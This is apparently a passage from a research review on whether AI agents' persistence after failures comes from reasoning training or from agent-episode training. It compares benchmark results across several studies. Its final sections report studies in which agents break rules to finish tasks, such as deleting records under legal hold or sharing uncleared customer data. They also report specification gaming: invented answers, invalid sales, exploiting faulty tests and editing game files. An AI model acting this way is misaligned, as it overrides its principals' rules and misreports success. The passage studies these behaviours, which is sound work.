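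*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (October 2026) finds that adding a small share of agent episodes to ordinary software data brings clear gains. Such episodes made up more than a quarter of Kimi-Dev's mid-training, so they could have mattered a good deal. However, the effect may depend on the base model and the scaffold. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) compares a base model with a version mid-trained with a small share of agent episodes, after identical supervised training of both. Mid-training made little difference in OpenHands, the scaffold used for the paper's standard tests, where the base model already did well. It had a larger effect on how well the agent coped with other scaffolds.

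*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an NVIDIA model, contains the closest test of Kimi-Dev's central claim. The researchers took a model already trained on examples of software agents and applied reinforcement learning to single-response code repair. They tested it before and after this stage, both in a fixed workflow and as an agent in OpenHands. There was no further agent training between the tests, so any change in the agent came from the single-response stage.

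| SWE-bench Verified | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow, average of four attempts | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| Workflow, at least one of four succeeds | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Agent, average of four attempts | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| Agent, at least one of four succeeds | 64.2% | 65.0% |

Yang, Liu and colleagues conclude, as Kimi-Dev does, that skill at code repair generalises across scaffolds. But the agent gained less than half as much as the workflow, and its gain of one percentage point, or 20 more successes in 2,000 attempts, could be chance. Unlike in Kimi-Dev's training, another language model judged most of the repairs, because many of the projects had no environment in which to run tests. A model that had already learned to work as an agent may also have had less to gain than one starting from single responses. The scores don't show whether the agent continued more often after a failed test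 or only wrote slightly better patches.

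## Yandex's comparison of reasoning data and tool data

Kimi-Dev's mid-training included simulated agent episodes, so we can't credit its later success as an agent to reasoning alone. The Russian technology company Yandex has trained on long reasoning both with and without tool data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that Yandex's Alice AI team trained from scratch, with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Most of the pretraining used 17.5 trillion tokens of general text. The last stage used 280 billion tokens and included long reasoning traces, which are chains of thought that language models wrote while solving hard math and programming problems.

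In this stage, the model learned to predict the next token of each trace, without attempting the problems itself or receiving rewards for correct answers. Yandex therefore tested whether long reasoning data helps an agent, but its results can't show what reinforcement learning on the same problems would have done.

### Agent scores before and after the last stage

The team saved the model before and after the last stage, gave both versions the same cold start on agent tasks, and tested them. The later version did better on every test. The table gives success rates with one attempt per task.

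| Test | What the agent does | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs software | 31.0% | 54.2% | +23.2 |
| VitaBench | deals with users and services | 15.7% | 23.6% | +7.9 |
| DeepPlanning, travel | plans under constraints | 15.8% | 20.8% | +5.0 |
| Tau2 | deals with users and services | 69.1% | 73.8% | +4.7 |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | plans under constraints | 26.7% | 29.2% | +2.5 |
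| BFCL | calls functions | 67.8% | 69.2% | +1.4 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the later version fixed about 116 more of the 500 bugs, far too many to be chance. The gain on BFCL is so small that a detail of the setup could explain it.

None of these scores measures what an agent did after a failure. As with Kimi-Dev, the large gain on software repair could come from greater persistence or from writing better code.

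The researchers also gave each version four attempts at every VitaBench task. The share of tasks solved at least once rose from 36.5% to 52.0%, about twice the percentage-point gain on a single attempt. The last stage therefore seems to have let the agent solve new tasks, as well as making it more reliable on tasks it could already do.

Yandex ran these tests itself and released only the later version, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison. The later version had also trained on 280 billion more tokens, and Yandex reports no third version trained on that many additional tokens of ordinary text. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) advises using developers' reports as evidence of what a training pipeline contained, but not relying on them alone to show which data caused an improvement.

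### What the last stage contained

Yandex's team concludes that the benefits of the reasoning stage extend to agent tasks, but the stage also gave the model practice with tools. The technical report's abstract describes a stage "for reasoning and agentic interaction", and the report's conclusion lists tool-use episodes in the stage's dataset. The later version in the comparison is evidently the released model, since the two have identical scores on AIME 2026 and three other tests of mathematics and programming. The rise from 31.0% to 54.2% therefore measures the joint effect of reasoning traces and tool data, and can't be attributed to transfer from reasoning alone.

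About 7 billion tokens of the tool data came from artificial environments with databases, in which an agent has to find, create, change and delete records and check the result. GLM-5.2 took an average of 27 steps when the researchers ran it on the harder tasks. Another billion tokens came from search questions that require following a chain of linked facts, with at least eight searches in the intended solution. The team also converted ordinary step-by-step text into tool use, and added episodes of software work and episodes recorded during its own reinforcement learning runs. The released model may therefore have imitated agents that had learned from rewards, even though it received no rewards itself.

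Any of these episodes that included a failed command could have directly taught the model to continue after one. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* warns that developers usually remove failed calls and retries when they clean transcripts for supervised training. Yandex does not say how many failed calls and retries remained in its episodes.

Other figures in the technical report are conflicting evidence about how much each kind of data contributed. In mathematics, the last stage raised the share of AIME 2026 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 33.3% to 96.7%. After a cold start, though, the later version's lead with a single attempt was only 3.8 points on HMMT 2026, another mathematics competition, and 6.6 points on Codeforces, while its lead on SWE-bench Verified was 23.2 points. If the agent had improved mainly because it reasoned better, we would expect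 a larger lead on the problems that the reasoning traces taught directly. This suggests that much of the agent's improvement came from the tool data, although points on different tests aren't equivalent and the cold starts for reasoning and agent tasks may have used different examples.

Yandex's separate tests of the tool data suggest the opposite. Adding the software episodes and related single-response examples raised the model's score by only 3 points on Yandex's software-engineering evaluation and by 7 on an internal approximation of it. Adding the search episodes raised its score on a search benchmark by about 3. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a similar gain for a much smaller model. After mid-training on agent episodes and a small round of supervised training, that model scored over 6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than comparison models given the same supervised training. If the tool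 data improved Yandex's model by only this much, the reasoning traces would account for most of the 23 points. But Yandex may have measured each addition on top of other tool data or in a shorter run, so the separate gains need not add up to the total.

The cold start may also have favoured the later version. Yandex stored its tool episodes in a particular chat format during pretraining and recommends the same format for any later cold start. If it followed its own advice, the later version had already been trained on that format before the cold start, while the earlier version had not.

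### Reasoning traces without tool data

Early in the project, Yandex trained a version of its model on the reasoning stage with no tool data. The team gave this version and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open base model with the same number of active parameters, the same agent cold start and then compared them. Yandex's version did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use episodes during pretraining closed much of the gap, and the resulting model matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. The team concludes that reasoning alone is not enough for agents, but gives no scores for this experiment.

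Saying that the reasoning traces were insufficient is a weaker claim than saying that nothing transferred from them. For example, if the traces alone had raised the model from 31% to 40% on software repair and Qwen stood at 55%, they would have helped considerably, but the model would still have trailed far behind. Qwen's base model also had different training data, which may have included tool use. Listing the versions by their last-stage training data shows which comparison is missing.

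| | No tool data | Tool data |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning traces | 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified | not reported |
| Reasoning traces | substantially below Qwen on most agent tests, no scores given | 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified |

Transfer from reasoning would show up as the difference between the two versions without tool data, and Yandex doesn't report it.

Adding tool data to the reasoning traces helped Yandex's model. This comparison is more informative than the one with Qwen because it involves two versions of Yandex's own model. The traces evidently lacked something that an agent needs. Unfamiliarity with tool calls is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since both versions had learned to make them during the cold start. The result fits the format-bound hypothesis, but it also fits a simpler explanation in which the model learned skills from the tool episodes, such as passing the result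 of one call to the next, that have little to do with persistence.

The difference remained after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The team trained models with and without agent data in their pretraining, again after the same cold start, and the model with agent data trained more stably and reached a higher level. This doesn't contradict Kimi-Dev's positive result, which also followed practice with simulated tools.

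### Long traces and visible habits

The team also tested which reasoning traces are worth training on. This test bears on whether long reasoning is useful because of backtracking and self-verification. The team extracted about a million competition-level problems from web pages and had a model solve each one eight times. When at least half of the solutions agreed on an answer, the team kept those and discarded the others.

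Training only on solutions shorter than 8,000 tokens substantially lowered performance on mathematics. Removing the short solutions did no harm or helped slightly, so the team kept those longer than 8,000 tokens. It then counted backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and useful steps in the traces. Selecting traces with backtracking improved performance only marginally over selecting by length, and selecting for verification or subgoal setting did not improve it further. The counting also took a lot of resources, and the team dropped these filters.

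This result could mean that the habits don't matter and models learn from something else in long traces, but it could also arise because the habit counts rose and fell closely with length, so filtering for length had already selected for the habits. If 95% of traces over 8,000 tokens contained backtracking, for example, keeping only those would remove one trace in twenty, and training on the rest would change little, however important backtracking was. The same problem probably affects verification even more. When Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, had a model label the strategies in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, self-verification was among the few that appeared most often.

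The length of a solution may be a proxy for the difficulty of the problem. Yandex found that training on strong models' solutions to easier problems lowered scores on hard mathematics, and hard problems tend to need long solutions. Li and colleagues used length as a sign of difficulty. They always kept a 5,000-token trace but kept a 2,500-token trace with probability (2,500 / 5,000)^2.5, or about 18%. Both this method and choosing traces that used several strategies worked better than choosing traces at random. The result for traces with several strategies suggests that the content of a trace matters, though it concerns the variety of strategies and not how often a model repeats one.

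Removing the habits is a more direct test than selecting for them. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that performance suffered both when its researchers cut self-reflection out of traces and when they left it in but dropped every trace above a length limit. The paper concludes that self-reflection and long reasoning both matter, and that self-reflection alone isn't enough. The two are still hard to separate, because cutting out reflection also shortens a trace, and dropping long traces leaves fewer examples to learn from.

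The strongest evidence that the habits matter comes from Gandhi and colleagues, who found that placeholder text of the same length did not help a small model. In another experiment, they trained Llama on mathematical web text selected and reworked to contain more of the four behaviours. After reinforcement learning, Llama improved as much as Qwen had. This is compatible with Yandex's result if a model needs some examples of backtracking but gains little from more. Llama showed almost no backtracking at the start, whereas Yandex was choosing among long solutions that were already full of it.

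More branching in the training data can even make results worse. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) improved supervised training results by removing the traces that most often branched into new approaches. It also gives an example of a student model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and branched repeatedly, as its teacher did. A model can evidently learn the unproductive form of a habit along with the useful one, and neither a count of how often the habit appears nor the length of the trace distinguishes them. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that discarding finished AIME solutions longer than 10,000 to 12,000 words worked well as a filter, but that much stricter limits quickly did harm because some long solutions were productive.

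Counting visible habits can also miss those that a model no longer writes out. Gandhi and colleagues saw this in Qwen. Early in training, it would write that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. It was still checking its results, but a count of verification phrases would have fallen.

Yandex's finding is therefore a reason not to judge what a trace teaches by counting its "wait"s, but it doesn't show that backtracking and verification are useless. The team judged its filters by scores on competition mathematics and did not repeat the comparison on agent tasks. Traces that recover from a wrong approach might be no better than other long traces for teaching a model to solve equations, but still be better for teaching an agent to respond to a failed command.

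## Agents trained directly on long episodes

Yandex's model did better as an agent once its training data included tool use. An agent may therefore keep going after a failed command because it trained on episodes in which an agent kept going, regardless of what it learned from mathematics. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) varied this kind of training directly in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*.

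### How much of an episode to imitate

The researchers used 59,407 recorded episodes in which a large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on command-line tasks. They kept only completed episodes and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate what DeepSeek had written at each step, without any rewards.

They trained four versions, each on a different amount of each episode. The 4K version learned to imitate the first 4,096 tokens that DeepSeek wrote in an episode, and the 8K, 12K and 16K versions the first 8,192, 12,288 and 16,384. The labels refer to the training material, not to how long the agent could work in the tests. Each version then attempted the Terminal-Bench tasks eight times.

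| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes without any error on the way | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Successes after at least one error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |

Every version started from the same Qwen3-8B, so that model's earlier reasoning training can't explain the differences between them. But the versions with longer limits trained on more text in total, so some of their advantage may come from the amount of text rather than from seeing the later parts of episodes.

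Dang and colleagues describe the 4K version as under-persistent. On a web-scraping task, it never recovered after seeing the main bug. It dismissed the bug as acceptable, edited the final report instead of the faulty data file, or spent its remaining budget on an unrelated error. The cut at 4,096 tokens may have taught it to stop early. The cut removed the later parts of long episodes, where DeepSeek was more likely to be dealing with failures, so only short episodes showed how DeepSeek decided that a task was finished.

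Longer material helped most clearly on a task to modernise an old Fortran program, where the build has to fail before the agent can repair it. The 4K version succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts, the 8K and 12K versions in 3 each, and the 16K version in 7. But the 16K version averaged 12.9 steps, fewer than the 8K version's 15.5. It recovered more often because it chose better repairs, so its higher success rate reflects competence as much as persistence.

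The table also can't show how often each version recovered from an error, because it leaves out attempts that hit an error and then failed. The share of successful attempts that included an error hardly changed, from 78% for the 4K version to 75% for the 16K version.

#### The evidence for over-persistence

The researchers argue that the 16K version overcorrected. On vim-terminal-task, the 8K version succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, with an average of 13.0 steps per attempt, and the 16K version succeeded in 3 of 8, with an average of 23.1. The paper calls each step, in which the agent acts and reads the result, an "episode".

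This example is weaker than it looks. Two agents that each succeed half the time would differ by at least two successes in about 45% of such comparisons, and Dang and colleagues treat gaps this small as noise. The 4K version, which is supposed to give up early, ran longest on the task, at 28.3 steps, and succeeded 4 times.

The 12K and 16K versions had almost the same number of successes across all tasks, but successful attempts averaged 10.8 steps for the 12K version and 12.7 for the 16K version. Some of that increase could come from the 16K version solving longer tasks, such as cracking an archive's password, which took it 32.6 steps on average. Comparing versions on a single task avoids this problem. On a task to repair a version conflict in a Python library, the 16K version and a version trained on selected episodes both succeeded in all eight attempts, but the first took 17.5 steps and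 the second 9.9. Extra steps can also do harm. In some failed runs on the web-scraping task, the 16K version had a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then broke the script while trying to fix it.

#### Choosing which episodes to continue

To build the versions with selected episodes, the researchers started from the 8K version and scored the next part of each long episode, up to a new limit of 12K or 16K. If H₁ is the old limit and H₂ the new one, the score is

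s = (1 / (H₂ − H₁)) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where the sum runs over the new tokens and p is the probability the 8K version gives to each. A high score means that the continuation resembles what the model already does. They then trained further on the highest-scoring quarter, half or three quarters of the episodes.

With a 16K limit, training on the top three quarters of episodes gave 126 successful attempts, compared with 110 from ordinary 16K training. Most of this gain seems to come from training in two stages, since two-stage training on all the eligible episodes gave 123. However, the choice of episodes mattered a lot on some tasks. The version trained on the top three quarters repaired the Fortran build in 7 of 8 attempts, while the one trained on the bottom three quarters did so only once. The researchers suggest that selection can remove the examples of recovery that a task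 depends on.

They also offer a mathematical account of why longer material stops helping. In simplified form, the trained model's excess error in imitating whole episodes is at most

B(H) + c × √((C(H) + log(2/δ)) / N)

with probability 1 − δ, where c is a constant. B(H) is the error from never seeing what happens after step H, and it falls as H grows. C(H) reflects how varied the histories are, and it rises with H while the number of episodes N stays the same. The bound concerns imitation and not success at tasks, and the researchers say that it does not explain over-persistence.

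### Reinforcement learning on whole episodes

Training an agent with rewards instead of imitation doesn't automatically teach it to recover flexibly. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small models by reinforcement learning on three simple games and a shopping site. In two of the games, scores improved and then collapsed. In one of these, the model's reasoning was varied early in training but later repeated the same fixed phrases across attempts, a pattern the paper calls the Echo Trap. Although this repetition is across attempts rather than within one, an agent left with a single line of reasoning has few alternatives to return to when that line fails.

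The turn limit during training also affects how long an agent learns to continue. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang and colleagues give an episode no reward if it reaches the limit K unfinished. They cite earlier findings that starting with a generous limit leads to unproductive actions, so they adjust the limit as training proceeds:

K_new = (1 − α) × K + α × (P90 + Δ)

P90 is the length within which 90% of recent successful episodes finished, Δ is a small allowance for longer attempts, and α sets how quickly the limit adjusts. If P90 stayed at 18 turns and Δ were 4, the limit would settle at 22. An agent trained this way gets no reward for succeeding on turn 40, even if it was initially willing to continue that long.

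#### A reward for effort

Developers can reward effort more directly. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a large open model, on 363 office-style tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. The model rarely solved the tasks at first, so they first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring episodes from another model, Kimi K2.6, and then used reinforcement learning.

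A program scored each episode by the fraction of the task's criteria it met, r_g. When r_g was below 0.5, the reward was the larger of r_g and an effort floor:

e = 0.05 × min(n, 6) + 0.05 if the episode ended normally + 0.05 if the agent used enough different tools

where n is the number of tool calls. Suppose an agent meets 1 of 10 criteria. If it makes one call and then stops normally, its reward is 0.10. If it makes six calls with the same tool before stopping, its reward is 0.35, even if the extra calls achieve nothing. The floor can reach 0.40, and it never adds to the reward of an episode that meets at least half the criteria.

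This directly trains a model not to quit at once. It does less to train persistence through a long task, because the floor stops rising after the sixth call and successful episodes typically took 30 to 40 turns. The preliminary imitation training may also have been necessary, since a bonus for each call had not stopped Yu's thinking model from abandoning its tools.

Mehta and colleagues then tested the model on 40 new tasks of the same kind as its training tasks, and on five outside benchmarks whose tasks they had kept out of training.

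| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the training kind | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon, office and general tool use | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |
| τ²-Bench, dealing with users and services | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4, calling functions | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |

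The largest gain on an outside benchmark was on Toolathlon, which had inspired the training tasks and shared some of their tools. The gains in software work are better evidence of transfer, because the training included no software engineering. However, they come from one training run, and the researchers don't claim that they are statistically significant.

Training also changed how the model worked on SWE-Bench Pro. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and less often looked up information it had already seen. In one task, a test failed because it still checked for the behaviour that the model had been told to change. The original model restored the old behaviour, while the trained model recognised that the test was outdated and kept to the requested change.

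The reward had no term for testing, so the rise in self-verification can't come from the effort floor alone. Mehta and colleagues didn't test the training stages separately, so the rise could come from imitating Kimi K2.6, from reinforcement learning, or from both. They also didn't train a version without the floor, and they acknowledge that it may account for some of the improvement in attempting and finishing tasks, for example on Toolathlon's office tasks, where an earlier test showed a rise from 0% to 16.5%.

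### How far the habits travel

A broad mixture of tasks may be important for this kind of transfer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, in the training environment and on average across the other four.

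| Training environment | 3B, same | 3B, others | 7B, same | 7B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, online shopping | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA, questions with a search engine | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft, a crafting game | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI, a grid world | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
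| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

The models kept less than a tenth of their gains when tested in another environment. Mehta's model gained an average of 5.4 points on the outside benchmarks, nearly a third of its gain on tasks like those it was trained on. But Mehta's model was much larger and was tested on different benchmarks, so the comparison can't establish that variety caused the better transfer.

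Some training hurt performance on other tasks. After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's score on WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers think the agent came to depend on the list. In another case, an agent trained on household tasks had to find an answer with a search engine. When its first search failed, it repeated nearly the same search until it ran out of chances. An agent trained on search questions also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific and recovered. If the household agent had learned to change its approach during training, that ability did not transfer. Xi and colleagues present these as illustrative runs and don't report how often each pattern occurred.

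#### Thinking while training as an agent

Written reasoning seems to help an agent keep its abilities outside the training environment. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time, with and without step-by-step thinking. One version of the model scored 38.3% on WebShop before this training. After it was trained on the household tasks of ALFWorld, its WebShop score fell to 30.5% with thinking and 1.0% without. Both forms of training produced large gains in ALFWorld, of 60.6 points with thinking and 51.3 without.

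Models scored lower outside their training environment without thinking in six of the seven comparisons. The exception was a version trained on WebShop, which scored slightly higher without it. The researchers suggest that writing out the reasoning stops a model from relying on shortcuts that work only in the training environment.

The experiment switched thinking off in both training and testing, so acting without thinking during the test may account for some of the loss. Even with thinking, training usually lowered scores elsewhere, so thinking reduced the loss but produced no new gains. The thinking was also ordinary step-by-step reasoning, not the product of long training on mathematics. Still, the result makes it harder to treat reasoning and agent training as alternatives, because an agent may need reasoning to carry over what it learned from agent training.

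### Whether tool training adds abilities or reliability

If training only makes a model's existing behaviour more frequent, an agent's recovery from failure must already have been present in its base model. Researchers test that premise by measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. *DeepSeek-R1*'s method raises pass@1, but *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the base models already contain the reasoning paths of models trained this way, and can solve as many problems or more when given enough attempts.

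Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extended the measure to agents. Pass@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may include up to T rounds of interaction. If c of n recorded attempts with limit T succeeded, the estimate is

Pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, for example, Pass@(8,T) is about 24%. Raising k shows what repeated tries can achieve, while raising T shows what further interaction adds. A question about the nationality of a film's director may need two searches, one for the director's name and one for the nationality. An agent limited to one search can't look up both, however many fresh attempts it gets.

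The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 200 questions with a search tool, then tested it on 100 new questions that each required two dependent searches. With 64 attempts of up to five rounds, the original model solved 77 questions and the trained model solved 81, including five that the original had missed. The original solved one that the trained model missed. With a single attempt, the original model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% compared with 33.5%. The trained model's advantage therefore appeared as attempts increased, the opposite of the pattern for training on reasoning alone.

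Zhai and colleagues conclude that training with tools widened the range of questions the agent could solve. The evidence is thin for such a broad claim. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. The original model would also fail all 64 attempts about 27% of the time on a question it solves in 2% of attempts, so it may already have been able to solve some of the "new" questions.

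When the same base model was instead trained to copy expert solutions to the same 200 problems, it solved only 73 of the test questions and tried far fewer distinct sequences of searches. Learning from its own attempts had preserved the variety an agent needs if its first approach fails.

The result provides little evidence about persistence, however, because the trained model did not learn to search for longer. Both the trained and original models stopped benefiting after two rounds. In the researchers' analysis, most of the change was in how the agent reasoned about what it found, which fits the competence hypothesis. The model also solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after training, so this small test showed no measurable transfer from tool use back to mathematics.

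The finding for reasoning-only training has exceptions too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a higher success rate than the base model's even with 256 attempts, but its method adds guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit. Reinforcement learning then consolidates the new reasoning patterns that the teacher provides.

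### Attributing a current model's tenacity

Developers now commonly train agents on both reasoning and tool use, so observing that a model persists isn't enough to tell which training made it persistent. The source matters in practice, for instance when a developer wants to stop an agent from breaking rules to finish a task.

The evidence that agents learn persistence from training on episodes is stronger than the evidence that it carries over from reasoning training. Dang and colleagues kept the reasoning training the same and changed how agents behaved after errors by changing only the agent episodes. Kimi-Dev and Nemotron-Cascade 2 come closest to the reverse experiment. They added single-response training to a model and found small or ambiguous effects on the agent. But episodes may not be the only source of persistence. Every version in Dang's study already had Qwen3's reasoning training,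 and a model without it might have learned much less from the same episodes.

The narrow transfer that Xi and colleagues found is also a problem for the simplest form of the episode explanation. If habits learned in one environment mostly stay there, an agent that recovers well in an unfamiliar one must have trained on a wide range of episodes or have some more general ability or disposition, which reasoning training could partly supply. If thinking carries habits from one environment to another, removing either reasoning training or episode training might remove most of the persistence, and there would be no meaningful way to say how much each contributed.

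Some of the persistence may come from the scaffold around the model, since a scaffold that restarts failed commands makes any model look more persistent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that recovery increasingly relies on the scaffold and that the scaffold's contribution is hard to separate from the model's.

In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after long trial and error. They did worse at preparing for later stages and remembering details when no error prompted them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to recheck its algebra without any outside signal, so if that habit had carried over fully, we might expect agents to catch more of these omissions themselves. Their dependence on error messages looks more like something learned from episodes that contain them, although forgetting details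 over a long task could cause the same failures.

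## When finishing the task means breaking a rule

The general-disposition hypothesis predicts that an agent will keep going even when a rule means it should stop. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Korean internet company NAVER, gave agents three tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. In the first, the agent is asked to shrink a record store below its size limit, which requires deleting records under a legal hold. In the second, it is asked for a software release that the release manager hasn't approved. In the third, it is asked for a customer list that includes people whose data the privacy policy doesn't clear for sharing. The agent can always stop and report the problem instead, and a program checks what it did.

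The researchers used prompts to make the agents more persistent. They added a line to the instruction telling the agent not to stop until the work was fully done. Whenever the agent tried to stop with the goal unmet, they sent a message telling it to reread the request and keep going, up to six times. They tested three open-weight models (GLM-4.7-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B) and one commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna. With the added prompts, the number of episodes with violations rose from 56 of 192 (29.2%) to 112 of 192 (58.3%), with an increase in all four models.

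Developers have a reason to use such prompts. On ten hard optimisation problems, the open models made 2.5 times as many tool calls with the prompts and submitted a valid solution in 78.9% of episodes, up from 60.0%.

The rise in violations may reflect obedience as much as persistence, because an agent that rightly stops receives repeated orders to continue. An agent with only an 8.5% chance of giving in to each of six reminders would give in during 41% (1 − 0.915⁶) of the episodes in which it would otherwise have stopped, which would be enough to produce the whole rise.

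The results also varied by task. With the added prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule in 11 of 16 episodes with the record store, 2 of 16 with the customer list and none with the unapproved release. The open models broke the release rule almost every time. A single disposition to finish the task regardless of the rules does not explain this pattern well.

### What a watching user changes

In four further conditions, the researchers kept the added prompts and had a scripted user reply whenever the agent finished a step or tried to stop. The silent user's turn contained only a notice that there was no response. The assenting user told the agent to continue, the trusting user told it to just handle the task, and the questioning user asked whether it was confident in its last action and why.

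| Condition | Three open models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No added prompts, no user | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Added prompts, no user | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Added prompts, silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Added prompts, assenting user | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Added prompts, trusting user | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Added prompts, questioning user | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a questioning user brings violations back to roughly the level seen without the added prompts, and that quiet users do not. The open models clearly committed fewer violations with a questioning user than with a trusting one. But even with a silent user, the violation rate was 22 points lower than for agents working alone. With a questioning user it was only another 5.5 points lower, a difference of 8 episodes in 144 that could be chance. Agents with a user also had to pause for approval before their first change to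 a file or database, so much of the benefit may come from the pauses rather than the questions.

Written explanations reduced violations in some models even without a user. When the researchers told agents to record what each decision was based on, the violation rate in three of the models fell from 51.4% to 35.4%. GPT-OSS 20B kept the record in every episode but broke the rules just as often.

The study provides evidence about the effects of instructions and oversight, not of training. It didn't test any model as it was before reasoning training, and the researchers don't claim that persistence from prompts is the same as persistence from training. Even in the condition without their prompts, the scaffold's system prompt told every model to keep working until the task was complete, so that condition wasn't neutral.

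### The same models before and after reasoning training

The earlier example of DeepSeek-R1 breaking rules covers only chess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes a broader comparison. Specification gaming means scoring well by doing something that the developers or users did not intend. The paper compares how four open-weight models do this before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning.

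Several of the eight settings put an obstacle in the way of a goal. A sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. A data-entry agent has to answer every task in a set, but one task's file is empty. A programming model gets three attempts to pass a set of tests, but one test's expected output is wrong.

The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%, including a 56% rise from DeepSeek-V3 to R1. These are relative increases, so a 56% rise would take a rate of 20% to about 31%. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

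This is the most direct evidence that reasoning training makes models more willing to reach a goal improperly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. Some of the original models didn't get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat, so part of the increase there reflects competence. The later models may also have learned to exploit faulty tests during their own training on code, which would help explain the larger rise in the coding settings. The researchers can't separate this from an effect of reasoning style. Some settings are a single multiple-choice question, so the model has no failed attempt to persist after, and none is a long agent task.

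The models within the pairs also differ in more than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For instance, R1 had supervised training on reasoning examples, and the later OLMo model had trained on comparisons between better and worse answers.

Other results from the same study are evidence against a strong drive to finish. When the researchers told current models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. A model set on finishing every task would have ignored that instruction. But permission to stop worked less well in the programming settings.

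More reasoning during the test had only a weak effect on gaming. All the models with adjustable reasoning gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. Two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at high effort.

#### How R1 can cheat without being good at recovery

R1's higher rate of gaming is compatible with METR's finding that it was poor at recovering from its mistakes, because the shortcuts Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose require little skill. Inventing a summary of a missing article takes one step, while repairing a program may take four: reading the error, finding its cause, changing the code and testing the change. If R1 got each step right 60% of the time, it would complete the repair only 13% of the time.

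Poor recovery can even increase cheating, because the agent gets stuck more often. Suppose two agents each take a shortcut in 20% of the cases in which they get stuck. If the first gets stuck on 30% of its tasks and the second on 80%, the first cheats on 6% of its tasks and the second on 16%, although they are equally willing to cheat when stuck. Tasks with no legitimate solution, such as the sales quota, remove this difference because every agent gets stuck on them.

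R1's gaming is therefore compatible with weak persistence. An agent that takes a shortcut after one failure has given up on the legitimate route, even though its result scores as a success.

The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) tested reasoning models on a small game in which they could edit the game's files instead of playing. Across several prompts, R1 edited files in 27.5% of its actions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 37.1%, but neither model did so under the plainest prompt. If reasoning training had given these models a fixed tendency to win by any means, it should have appeared under that prompt too.

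### Questions that have no answer

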